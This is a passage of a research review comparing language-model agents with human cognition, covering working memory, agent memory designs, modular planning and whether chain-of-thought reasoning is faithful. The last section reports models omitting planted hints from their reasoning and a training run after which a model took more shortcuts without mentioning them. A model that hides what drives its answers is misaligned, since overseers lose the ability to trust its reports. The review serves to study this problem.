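In people, interference is closely connected with how little they can hold in mind at once. ACT-R reproduces this limit without a fixed number of slots. Its cues share a constant amount of activation, so each additional cue weakens the rest. *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory* (Anderson and Matessa, 1997) uses this limited activation to model how people recall lists. It also uses partial matching, in which the model sometimes retrieves an item that only resembles the one it needs. A language model has no comparable store to fill. Its whole prompt remains available until the scaffold removes something, and the designer decides how many memories to put in the prompt.

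Language models nevertheless make some of the mistakes that psychologists associate with limited working memory. In N-back, a task from CogBattery, the subject judges whether each letter in a stream matches the one $N$ places earlier. People do worse as $N$ increases, and they are especially prone to accept lures, which are letters that match a neighbouring position instead. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found the same pattern in 15 models with up to 14 billion weights. The median $d'$, which is 0 at chance and rises as responses separate matches from non-matches more clearly, fell from 2.57 at $N = 1$ to 0.52 at $N = 6$. At $N = 2$, the models accepted 79% of neighbouring lures but 4% of other non-matches.

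All the letters were still in the prompt, so forgetting could not explain the models' errors. Gong tested two other explanations, both involving attention, the operation by which a language model gives weight to earlier parts of its input. Attention might focus on the wrong letter, or it might focus on the right one while information from nearby letters also affected the answer.

The second explanation fits better. When a model missed a true match, the components that mattered most for the task had given more weight to a neighbouring position in only 7% to 16% of cases. Lures did attract attention, since they contain the letter the model is searching for. But a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell lures from matches almost perfectly, even on most of the trials the model got wrong, so the model's answers made little use of information it already had.

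Gong then intervened. Making attention more precise raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters stood in the other positions raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and difficulty. The second intervention requires knowing the right position in advance, so engineers can't use it as a repair, but it is good evidence about the cause.

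Some psychologists also attribute human errors on this task to interference. That makes Gong's result more significant than a match in scores, because it concerns the process and comes from changing that process. But the resemblance is to only one theory of human working memory. The models were also fairly small, and their prompts included the correct answers for all the earlier letters, which people would not see.

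### Five memories in twenty-five experiments

*MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a scaffold's memory makes an agent's behaviour more human, which none of the work above establishes. It turns 25 psychological tasks into a collection of interactive environments called MindGym and runs small agents in them. The tasks include N-back, slot machines, splitting money with a partner and inflating a balloon that may burst. They run as a closed loop, so an odd choice affects what the agent faces next.

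GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash each played with five memory designs and without extended reasoning. Four simple designs give the model no memory of earlier trials ("stateless"), a complete record ("cumulative"), the six latest trials ("window"), or the six whose wording is most similar to the current situation ("retrieval"). In the fifth, "surprise", the model forecasts what will happen next. A bad forecast marks the start of a new event, and the model replaces the record of the previous event with a summary.

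An agent in a closed loop soon has a history that no participant had, so Cao and colleagues needed to estimate what people would have done in its place. For each task, they trained a recurrent neural network, a small network that reads a sequence step by step, to predict people's next choice from their history. Most of the networks learned from more than 500 people's data. When predicting the choices of new people, the networks were on average 38 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

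The frozen network then gives a probability to each choice that the agent makes. The likelihood score, $\bar{S}$, is the average logarithm of these probabilities, which is the NLL without its minus sign. A score closer to zero means that the network finds the agent's choices more typical of people. "Completeness" puts this on a more readable scale. If $R$ is the score for choosing at random and $H$ is the average score of real people whom the network had not seen in training, then

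$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\bar{S} - R}{H - R}$$

so random choices get 0 and people get 1 on average.

Exaggerating the majority's preference worsened the score in the tests of base models and Centaur, but it improves the score here because a network that models people scores the agent's choices. KL divergence corrects for this by comparing the agent's probabilities with the network's. It is 0 if the agent chooses each option exactly as often as the network predicts people would, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

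The earlier choice between 3 sure points and a gamble, where 70% of people take the sure points, shows the difference:

| Agent | Average likelihood score | Completeness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure points 70% of the time | −0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the sure points | −0.36 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.78 | 0 | 0.09 |

The second agent gets by far the best likelihood score even though it doesn't behave like any population of people. On average, the score equals minus the sum of the KL divergence and the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. An agent can therefore improve its score by becoming more like people or just by becoming more predictable.

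### What memory changed

Memory raised the likelihood scores. Across 23 tasks with distinct options, average completeness was 0.664 without memory and 0.885 with it. In the 17 tasks that have a best available choice, agents with memory also made that choice more often, by 7.5 percentage points on average.

| Memory design | Completeness: GPT | DeepSeek | Qwen | KL divergence: DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
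| Stateless | 0.833 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| Cumulative | 1.005 | 0.944 | 0.835 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Window | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.775 | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| Retrieval | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.750 | 0.241 | 0.186 |
| Surprise | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.806 | 0.186 | 0.139 |

The KL divergence results suggest less human likeness than the completeness figures, on which GPT with a full record appears as human as a person. Cao and colleagues could calculate KL divergence for DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks. With the cumulative, window and surprise designs, between 76% and 95% of the gain in likelihood came from more predictable choices. The remaining improvement was small, and none of the changes from the stateless agent was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

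The retrieval design increased the divergence for both models. It did significantly worse on this measure than the window design, although both supply six trials and use about the same amount of text. This matters because searching a store for similar entries is the standard approach in agent scaffolds. The result may not apply to all such scaffolds, because this version matched words rather than meanings, and the trials of a psychological task often have nearly identical wording. In N-back, a search by similarity can lose the order of the latest letters, which is essential to the task.

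Likelihood can be a misleading measure on N-back. Without memory, GPT saw only the current letter, so it could not do the task. It answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time, and its accuracy, corrected for matches being rarer, was no better than chance. Yet its completeness was 1.101, higher than that of real people. With a full record, its corrected accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its completeness fell to 0.975. People also answer "non-match" on most trials, so always giving that answer earns a good likelihood score. By KL divergence, always answering "non-match" is less human (0.249) than DeepSeek and Qwen with any of the memories (0.042 to 0.197).

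An agent that repeated the best single answer throughout would have scored at least as well as people on 17 of the 20 tasks.

In each of the two-step task's 100 training rounds, a player chooses one of three doors, then one of three more, and receives resources whose prices change. GPT with a full record had a completeness of 1.249, but it repeated its previous first door 95.8% of the time. When the human-trained network played by itself, it repeated its previous first door 49.5% of the time on average, and the rate was nearly always between 39% and 63% across simulated experiments. GPT's score is high because the network predicts each choice given the agent's own history. Once a player has chosen the same door thirty times, another repeat is a reasonable prediction, even though few people would have done so. Centaur's success when given only sequences of key presses had a similar explanation.

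The result also holds when the agents are compared directly with participants, without the network, so it wasn't just a quirk of scoring. After a rewarded round, people repeated their first choice only about 25% of the time if the goal had since reversed. GPT with three of the memory designs, and DeepSeek with all four, repeated it 81% to 99% of the time. So memory made these agents stick to past choices in a way that people don't. The models were also post-trained assistants, which tend to vary their choices less than people do.

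Memory made some behaviour more human. In one slot-machine task, DeepSeek's tendency to repeat a choice came to depend on whether that choice had just paid off, much as it does for people. But across 44 features of behaviour in nine tasks, the share within the range of the human-trained networks fell from 53% without memory to between 34% and 47% with it. Memory hardly changed behaviour in the balloon task, where people pumped about 37 times per balloon and no agent averaged more than about five.

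### How far to trust the yardstick

The main weakness of these scores is that the networks learned from people's histories, and the agents' histories were often different. To score a player who has opened the same door in nearly every round, the network has to extrapolate from people who mostly switched. Its estimate could be badly wrong even if it predicts ordinary participants well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a better test, in which people would continue from the agents' histories.

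There is reasonable evidence that the networks capture ordinary human behaviour. When they played by themselves, they matched held-out participants on all 14 features the researchers could compare. The findings about repeated doors and cautious pumping are more reliable than the likelihood scores, because they come from comparing whole runs with people's. The KL figures are approximate, since Cao and colleagues had to reconstruct the agents' probabilities by resubmitting the saved prompts. GPT's interface returned no probabilities at all. Five runs per combination are also too few to establish which memory is best for a particular task.

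The tasks are text versions without time pressure, and nobody collected human data in that format. This matters especially for memory, because much of the evidence for ACT-R is about how long people take to remember. Each agent also started every run with an empty memory, so the experiment covers only memory within a task, not over weeks.

None of the five designs strengthens a record each time the agent uses it, as ACT-R does, or lets it fade gradually. Cao and colleagues propose adding memories that modify their stored records. An ACT-R memory would be an obvious candidate, and it could be compared with the six-trial window. KL divergence and the repetition of choices would be better measures of success than completeness.

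## Planning: splitting a task into modules, and how people plan

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they rarely work out every step of a long task before they start. Many agents, by contrast, write out a full list of steps first.

### How people plan

One human method is means-ends analysis, the strategy of Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, which works by reducing the difference between the current state and the goal. If something blocks a useful move, clearing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until the others are out of the way, so moving them becomes a subgoal, which is a smaller version of the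 same puzzle.

A good subgoal reduces the effort of planning. Someone who has to cross a city's only bridge can plan the route to the bridge and then the route from it, which leaves far fewer combinations to consider. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people choose subgoals by weighing how well they will do the task against the effort of planning it. They worked out the theory's predictions for 11,117 planning tasks on networks of connected points, and studied how 806 people divided up tasks on 30 such networks.

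People also look only a short way ahead. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reviews evidence that people's solutions to the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi, get further from the shortest one as the puzzle demands more look-ahead. Chess players search more deeply as they gain expertise. People may also save effort by dropping a whole line of search as soon as one position in it looks bad, a proposal described in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*.

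People revise their plans as they go. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, participants watched disks of different sizes scroll down a touchscreen. At each step they could touch one of two neighbouring disks, and larger disks were worth more points. They behaved as if they could do only a limited amount of thinking, either looking less far ahead so they could recalculate more often, or recalculating less often so they could look further ahead.

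Constantly recalculating would waste effort, though, so people also commit to plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what a person will do. Someone who intends to take the morning train stops comparing it with driving unless something changes, and arranges the rest of the day around it.

### The Modular Agentic Planner on one puzzle

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides planning among six modules inspired by functions of the human brain. *Nature Communications* published it in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. The details below come from *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023), which includes the prompts. Every module is GPT-4 with different instructions and usually two or three worked examples.

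MAP's Tower of Hanoi replaces the pegs with three lists, A, B and C, and the disks with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 could rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training text. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only join a list in which every number is smaller, so 0 acts as the largest disk. For example, all three numbers might start in A and have to end up in C.

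| Module | Receives | Returns at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | The current lists and the final goal | A subgoal: 0 in A, 1 and 2 in B |
| Actor | The current lists, the subgoal and any feedback | Two possible moves: 2 to B, or 2 to C |
| Monitor | The current lists and a proposed move | "Valid" or "invalid", with reasons |
| Predictor | The current lists and a proposed move | The lists after that move |
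| Evaluator | The predicted lists and the subgoal | An estimate of how many moves remain |
| Orchestrator | The current lists and the subgoal | Whether the lists match the subgoal |

Both of the Actor's moves are valid. If it had proposed moving 1, the Monitor would have returned feedback that 1 is not at the end of its list, and the Actor would have had to try again. MAP then looks one move further: the Actor proposes two follow-ups to each option, the Predictor works out the resulting lists, and the Evaluator scores them. Moving 2 to C is the right choice, because 1 can then go to B and 2 can join it there. After these three moves, the Orchestrator marks the subgoal as reached, and MAP searches for the remaining four moves. It outputs the plan only once it is complete.

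The Evaluator's scoring rule, which GPT-4 wrote, has a flaw that affects this example. For each number, the rule adds the distance from its correct position within a list, plus a penalty if the number is in the wrong list. GPT-4 also wrote that the rule never overestimates the moves remaining, which is false. With 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, one move completes the subgoal, but the rule gives 1 plus the penalty. It gives the same score if 1 and 2 are swapped, although that position is three moves away. The two positions follow from different first moves, so if the Evaluator applied the rule exactly, MAP could choose between a good first move and a bad one at random.

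MAP's designers built in some of its human-looking features. The TaskDecomposer's prompt explains the strategy of clearing the way for the largest item, which experimenters sometimes teach to human participants, so its sensible subgoals are not evidence that GPT-4 divides tasks as people do. MAP's search is also shallow, like a person's, but Mondal and colleagues fixed its depth at two moves because a third took more computation without improving the results.

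### What the modules added

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP to GPT-4 alone (with and without worked examples) and to two methods that combine several model calls. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved.

| Task | GPT-4 asked directly | Best alternative to MAP | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three numbers | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four numbers | 2 | 5 | 24 |
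| Shortest path between rooms, four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Path to a reward after a door is locked | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Path to a reward after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Delivering goods by truck and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (stacking blocks, with misleading names) | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

On a set of questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, MAP answered 87.7% correctly, about the same as people (87.0%) and slightly more than GPT-4 with a chain of thought (84.7%).

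They then removed parts of MAP on the three-number Tower of Hanoi:

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| No TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| No search ahead | 32% | 0% |
| No Monitor | 27% | 31% |

So the modules raised accuracy, and the Monitor mattered most. An earlier study had found that language models often propose moves between unconnected rooms, yet identify the same moves as impossible when asked about them separately. The Monitor adds this separate check. MAP also uses far more computation, with about 43 model calls per puzzle, but the extra calls can't fully explain its accuracy, because multi-agent debate solved only 25% of the puzzles. In that method, several copies of GPT-4 discuss the answer without specialised roles.

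The wording of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle probably matters a great deal. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) reported that ChatGPT produced near-optimal solutions, and treated them as evidence that human-like planning might be developing. GPT-4 scored 11% on the version with lists, which suggests that familiarity with the puzzle may explain some of ChatGPT's success, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

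These scores also predate reasoning models. Mondal and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 and January 2024. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, nearly twice MAP's score, from a plain prompt without separate modules.

### Missing modules and damaged brains

Mondal and colleagues match most of the modules to regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers connect with detecting conflict between possible responses. They match the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex. They support each match with earlier brain research, but their own experiments measure only how well MAP performs.

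Researchers could test this analogy. If the Monitor has the same function as the anterior cingulate, people with damage there should make the errors that MAP makes without its Monitor. Mondal and colleagues did not compare MAP with patients, and no published study seems to have compared the errors of a scaffold missing a module with those of patients. Existing research on patients gives little support to the match between the Monitor and the anterior cingulate.

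The largest challenge to it comes from Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*. They gave 176 patients with damage to specific parts of the brain the Stroop test, in which a person sees a word such as "yellow" printed in red and has to name the ink colour. Performance depended on the outer part of the left frontal lobe, with no sign that it depended on the anterior cingulate. The study could have detected such an effect, because the same method showed that damage to the inner frontal lobe affected a word-fluency task. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices*, found something similar in a group of only six patients. Those with more damage to the anterior cingulate handled conflict between two rules normally, whereas patients with damage to the outer prefrontal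 cortex lost the ability to adapt after a conflict.

The evidence is mixed. Glascher (2012) mapped damage in 344 patients and linked conflict monitoring to a network that includes the anterior cingulate and the outer prefrontal cortex. In *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical brain activity in 68 stroke patients. The six with damage to one part of the right anterior cingulate had a much weaker response to feedback that they had succeeded. But in MAP, the Orchestrator detects success, so this result would connect the region to a different module. The study also measured a brain signal, not planning mistakes.

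Patients sometimes make the errors that removing the Monitor causes. In a small comparison, people with damage to the outer prefrontal cortex broke the rules of a tower puzzle significantly more often than healthy people. *The Effects of Adult Ageing and Culture on the Tower of London* cites studies in which such patients were also slower and needed more moves. An abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* attributes the planning problems of patients with left frontal damage to rule-breaking rather than to a worse strategy. But these errors mostly follow damage outside the region Mondal and colleagues chose.

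Even a match in rule-breaking would be weak evidence, because a system that loses its only check on illegal moves is almost certain to make some. A stronger test would compare the whole pattern of errors. For example, it could check whether removing the TaskDecomposer causes the most errors on the problems that are hardest for patients with anterior prefrontal damage, and fewer on those that are hardest for other patients.

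*Beyond Scaling* (2026) makes a broader claim, comparing large language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who may speak fluently and know a great deal but fail at tasks with many steps. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three such patients, who scored well on tests of language and intelligence but had severe difficulty with a set of simple, open-ended tasks. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the rest. A language model that proposes an illegal move has also failed at a multi-step task, but in a different way.

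Researchers have also disrupted parts of language models themselves and compared the models' language with that of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), as the damage increased, the models first gave related but wrong names, then invented words, and finally failed to name the picture at all. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that models and people show the same symptoms, but in very different combinations.

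*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between parts of a text) whose removal produced answers typical of two kinds of aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's. Leaving out heads that tied in the rankings, the two sets shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. These experiments concern language, not planning, but they suggest that engineers can't assume a model's abilities divide the way a patient's do.

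### Whether agents keep to their plans

MAP's code controls the order in which its modules run. Many scaffolds, like the one in the spreadsheet run, only put the plan in the prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often three recent models followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task in an ordinary reason-then-act loop with the plan in its prompt. The researchers counted a run as faithful only if it included every checkable step in the planned order, but they allowed extra actions in between.

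According to an automatic check, agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, and in 42% to 68% of runs on a second set of web tasks. They kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. The exact figures are uncertain because it is often hard to judge whether an action carries out a step. Two people who checked 100 runs agreed only weakly with each other ($\kappa = 0.35$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and about as weakly with the automatic check.

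Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They score compliance as

$$PC = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

where $C$ is the share of planned phases that appear, $O$ is the share that first appear in the right order, and $F$ falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has $C = 0.5$, $O = 0.5$ and $F = 1$, which gives 0.63. One that does everything but starts by reproducing the bug has $O = 0.75$ and scores 0.91.

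Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. This resembles the human trade-off between effort and results, although neither study recorded people doing the same tasks. Other departures look more like distraction. As a run gets longer, a growing record of files and error messages competes with the plan for the model's attention. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, and the reminders kept agents from pursuing irrelevant subgoals such as exploring unrelated folders. However, measured compliance with the plan clearly improved for only one model, so the reminders may have helped partly by repeating the goal.

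Agents can also commit too early. With no plan in the prompt, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it, and their runs became shorter and less successful. But an elaborate plan can also get an agent stuck. In some tasks that were solved only without the plan, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. A person might get stuck in the same way, though Bratman's account allows for reconsidering an intention when there is a reason to. The repeated test failures gave these agents a reason, but they kept revising the patch.

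### Separate planners and single loops

In Oota and colleagues' experiments, adding a plan to the prompt changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in every combination of model and task, and sometimes lowered it. Enforcing the plan's structure in code helped much more. With a hierarchical executor, which hands each subgoal to a separate worker, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the household tasks, compared with 48% when the plan was only in the prompt. On software repairs, it completed 44%, compared with 36%.

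An executor that carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result scored even higher on the household tasks, at 92%, so part of that gain came from extra attempts. An automatic judge's ratings of plan quality were surprisingly weakly related to success on individual tasks, with a correlation of at most 0.18.

Oota and colleagues also let the models choose between four kinds of planning based on human planning: a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search through alternatives. People are thought to pick whichever suits the situation. The models usually did worse when choosing for themselves than they would have by always using the best single method. Letting a model think before choosing did not reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks from 72% to 66%.

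Separating the roles doesn't automatically improve planning. Sompalle's ICLR workshop paper *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent with two split designs, using 15 tasks per condition. One design separated planning from execution but kept a shared memory, and the other separated planning, execution and memory. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the fully separated design on all five quality measures, though the planning scores were close (4.77 and 4.63 out of 10). Every design completed every task.

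Sompalle recommends separate roles when there are many distractors, because the single agent's running time more than tripled as their number rose from 6 to 25, while the fully separated design's grew by 38%. But the single agent started out so much faster that it still finished first with 25 distractors, in 231 seconds compared with 260. The case for separation in this experiment therefore depends on whether the times would keep growing this way with more distractors. The experiment also used an old model, which could finish all the tasks anyway.

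### Planning inside the trained model

A scaffold's diagram is most misleading when the model has already learned a procedure in training. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the plan from the prompt. Devstral-small, a model trained specifically for coding, still went through most of the four phases in the usual order, while GPT-5 mini followed a shorter version. Both models lost only a little accuracy. When the prompt told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first anyway.

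The DeepSeek models tended to follow the plan less closely than the others, yet their performance suffered more when Liu and colleagues removed it, especially that of DeepSeek-R1. The plan evidently influenced them in some way other than as a list of steps to carry out. Small changes could also have effects that would be bizarre in a person. For example, asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish by summarising its changes led to malformed tool calls in 413 of the runs.

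These results show that a procedure can be in a model's weights without appearing in the scaffold. They don't show how much planning has moved into the newest models, and the four that Liu and colleagues tested differ widely. A method for choosing subgoals may also be in the weights. According to *Learning to Decompose*, neural networks that learn to find their way through a set of connected points develop human-like preferences for particular subgoals, whereas MAP's designers had to put a strategy for choosing subgoals into a prompt.

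*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* takes agent diagrams much more literally. It describes a loop of forming a goal, planning, acting, reflecting and revising as an approximation of the "intentional cycle" in cognitive psychology. For an agent like MAP, the diagram at least shows correctly which call comes next, because code enforces the order. But the diagram of a reasoning model in a plain loop may have only one box, even though the model compares routes, checks moves and abandons a plan within one long chain of thought.

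## Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

A reasoning model may write pages of text before it answers a question. This text often resembles a person thinking aloud, with false starts, doubts and the occasional "wait". The text is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. Faithfulness is harder to establish than this resemblance, partly because a chain of thought can have three different roles.

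Written reasoning can be part of the computation. A model adding 357 and 468 might write that 7 + 8 makes 15 and that it carries 1, and its later tokens depend on that 1. A chain of thought can also be a report of reasons, as when a model writes that it chose an answer because an expert recommended it. Such a report could be true even if the model would have given the same answer without writing it. Or the model may have already settled on an answer and continue to produce sentences that neither affect nor explain it. One chain can contain all three kinds of text.

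Some problems require the model to do part of the computation in the text, because its fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can perform before it has to output a token. In "maximally serial" tasks, the steps have to happen one after another. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, because of this limit, replacing the chain of thought in such tasks with text that doesn't depend on its content reduces accuracy to what is achievable without a chain. But even when the answer depends on the chain, the chain can leave out something that influenced the answer.

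### Planting a hint

One way to test written reasoning is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, but gave other reasons for choosing it. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

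Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong answer, say C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

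The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases left after step 3. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had found much lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025): 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The last of these matters a great deal, as Young's two scoring methods show:

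| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a judge model | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and then judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking data that lists C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found C | 79.4% | 88.4% |

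The judge model was used to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledging the hint, and used a panel of three models only if it found no such phrase. If a chain of reasoning mentions the professor and then reaches the professor's answer by a dubious argument of its own, the phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the judge might not. A single percentage therefore depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model.

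Young also compared the reasoning with the final reply. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced it. Either way, someone who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

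Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working and so gives the model something to discuss.

Similar problems occur on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models are generally more faithful on this test, but not completely faithful.

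*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined the reasoning models produced when counting items in a sequence. Of 80 correct answers on sequences longer than the models could reliably count, 30 came with no actual count in the visible text. But some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so a few of the missing counts may have been in text the researchers couldn't see.

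### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

To find out whether an answer needs the text, researchers can change the text and see what happens to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the best-known tests of this kind. In one of their problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. Lanham and colleagues intervened on such chains in four ways:

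- They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already the same, the later sentences weren't needed.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. With 20% in place of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.
- They replaced the chain with dots, to see whether extra processing alone would help.
- They reworded the chain, in case its exact phrasing carried hidden information.

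The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit for that model came from the content of the reasoning. The model was an early assistant whose written reasoning averaged only four sentences.

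Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the cutting test to modern reasoning models. After each sentence $i$ they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. They then found the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after the first four sentences. The largest jump comes at the third sentence, which Scalena and colleagues would call the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's chains, depending on the task, and 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and checks, but the answer stayed the same.

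They also altered numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after the boundary. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after.

This is good evidence that the earlier text is part of the computation, at least on the problems Scalena and colleagues kept, where reasoning had made a large difference. Their conclusion that the later text has little or no influence seems too strong, because heavily corrupting it still changed 28% of the answers. Later text that checks the answer and finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, but the check would have mattered if there had been an error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought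 Reasoning* (2026) also finds that later steps contribute little, but it finds that the drop in influence comes later, at about the fifth of six steps on school mathematics problems.

Corruption tests can also mislead when a chain ends by stating its answer, with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that corrupting the last third of such chains lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the closing line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been following the stated answer, so the test revealed little about where the computation took place.

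Garcia then gave models correct working followed by a line stating a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion weights followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-weight model in 30%, and a 32-billion-weight model in about 1%. The weakness therefore mainly affects tests on small models, which researchers often use because they are cheap to run.

Training a model to pass these tests could also make them useless. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding models when a cut to their reasoning changes the answer encourages shorter and less informative reasoning, while rewarding them when a mistake inserted into it changes the answer discourages self-correction. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the share of shortcuts that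 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Comparing the text with what happens inside

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can compare its written reasoning with that activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They also had another language model read the reasoning written up to that point and judge whether it had indicated an answer.

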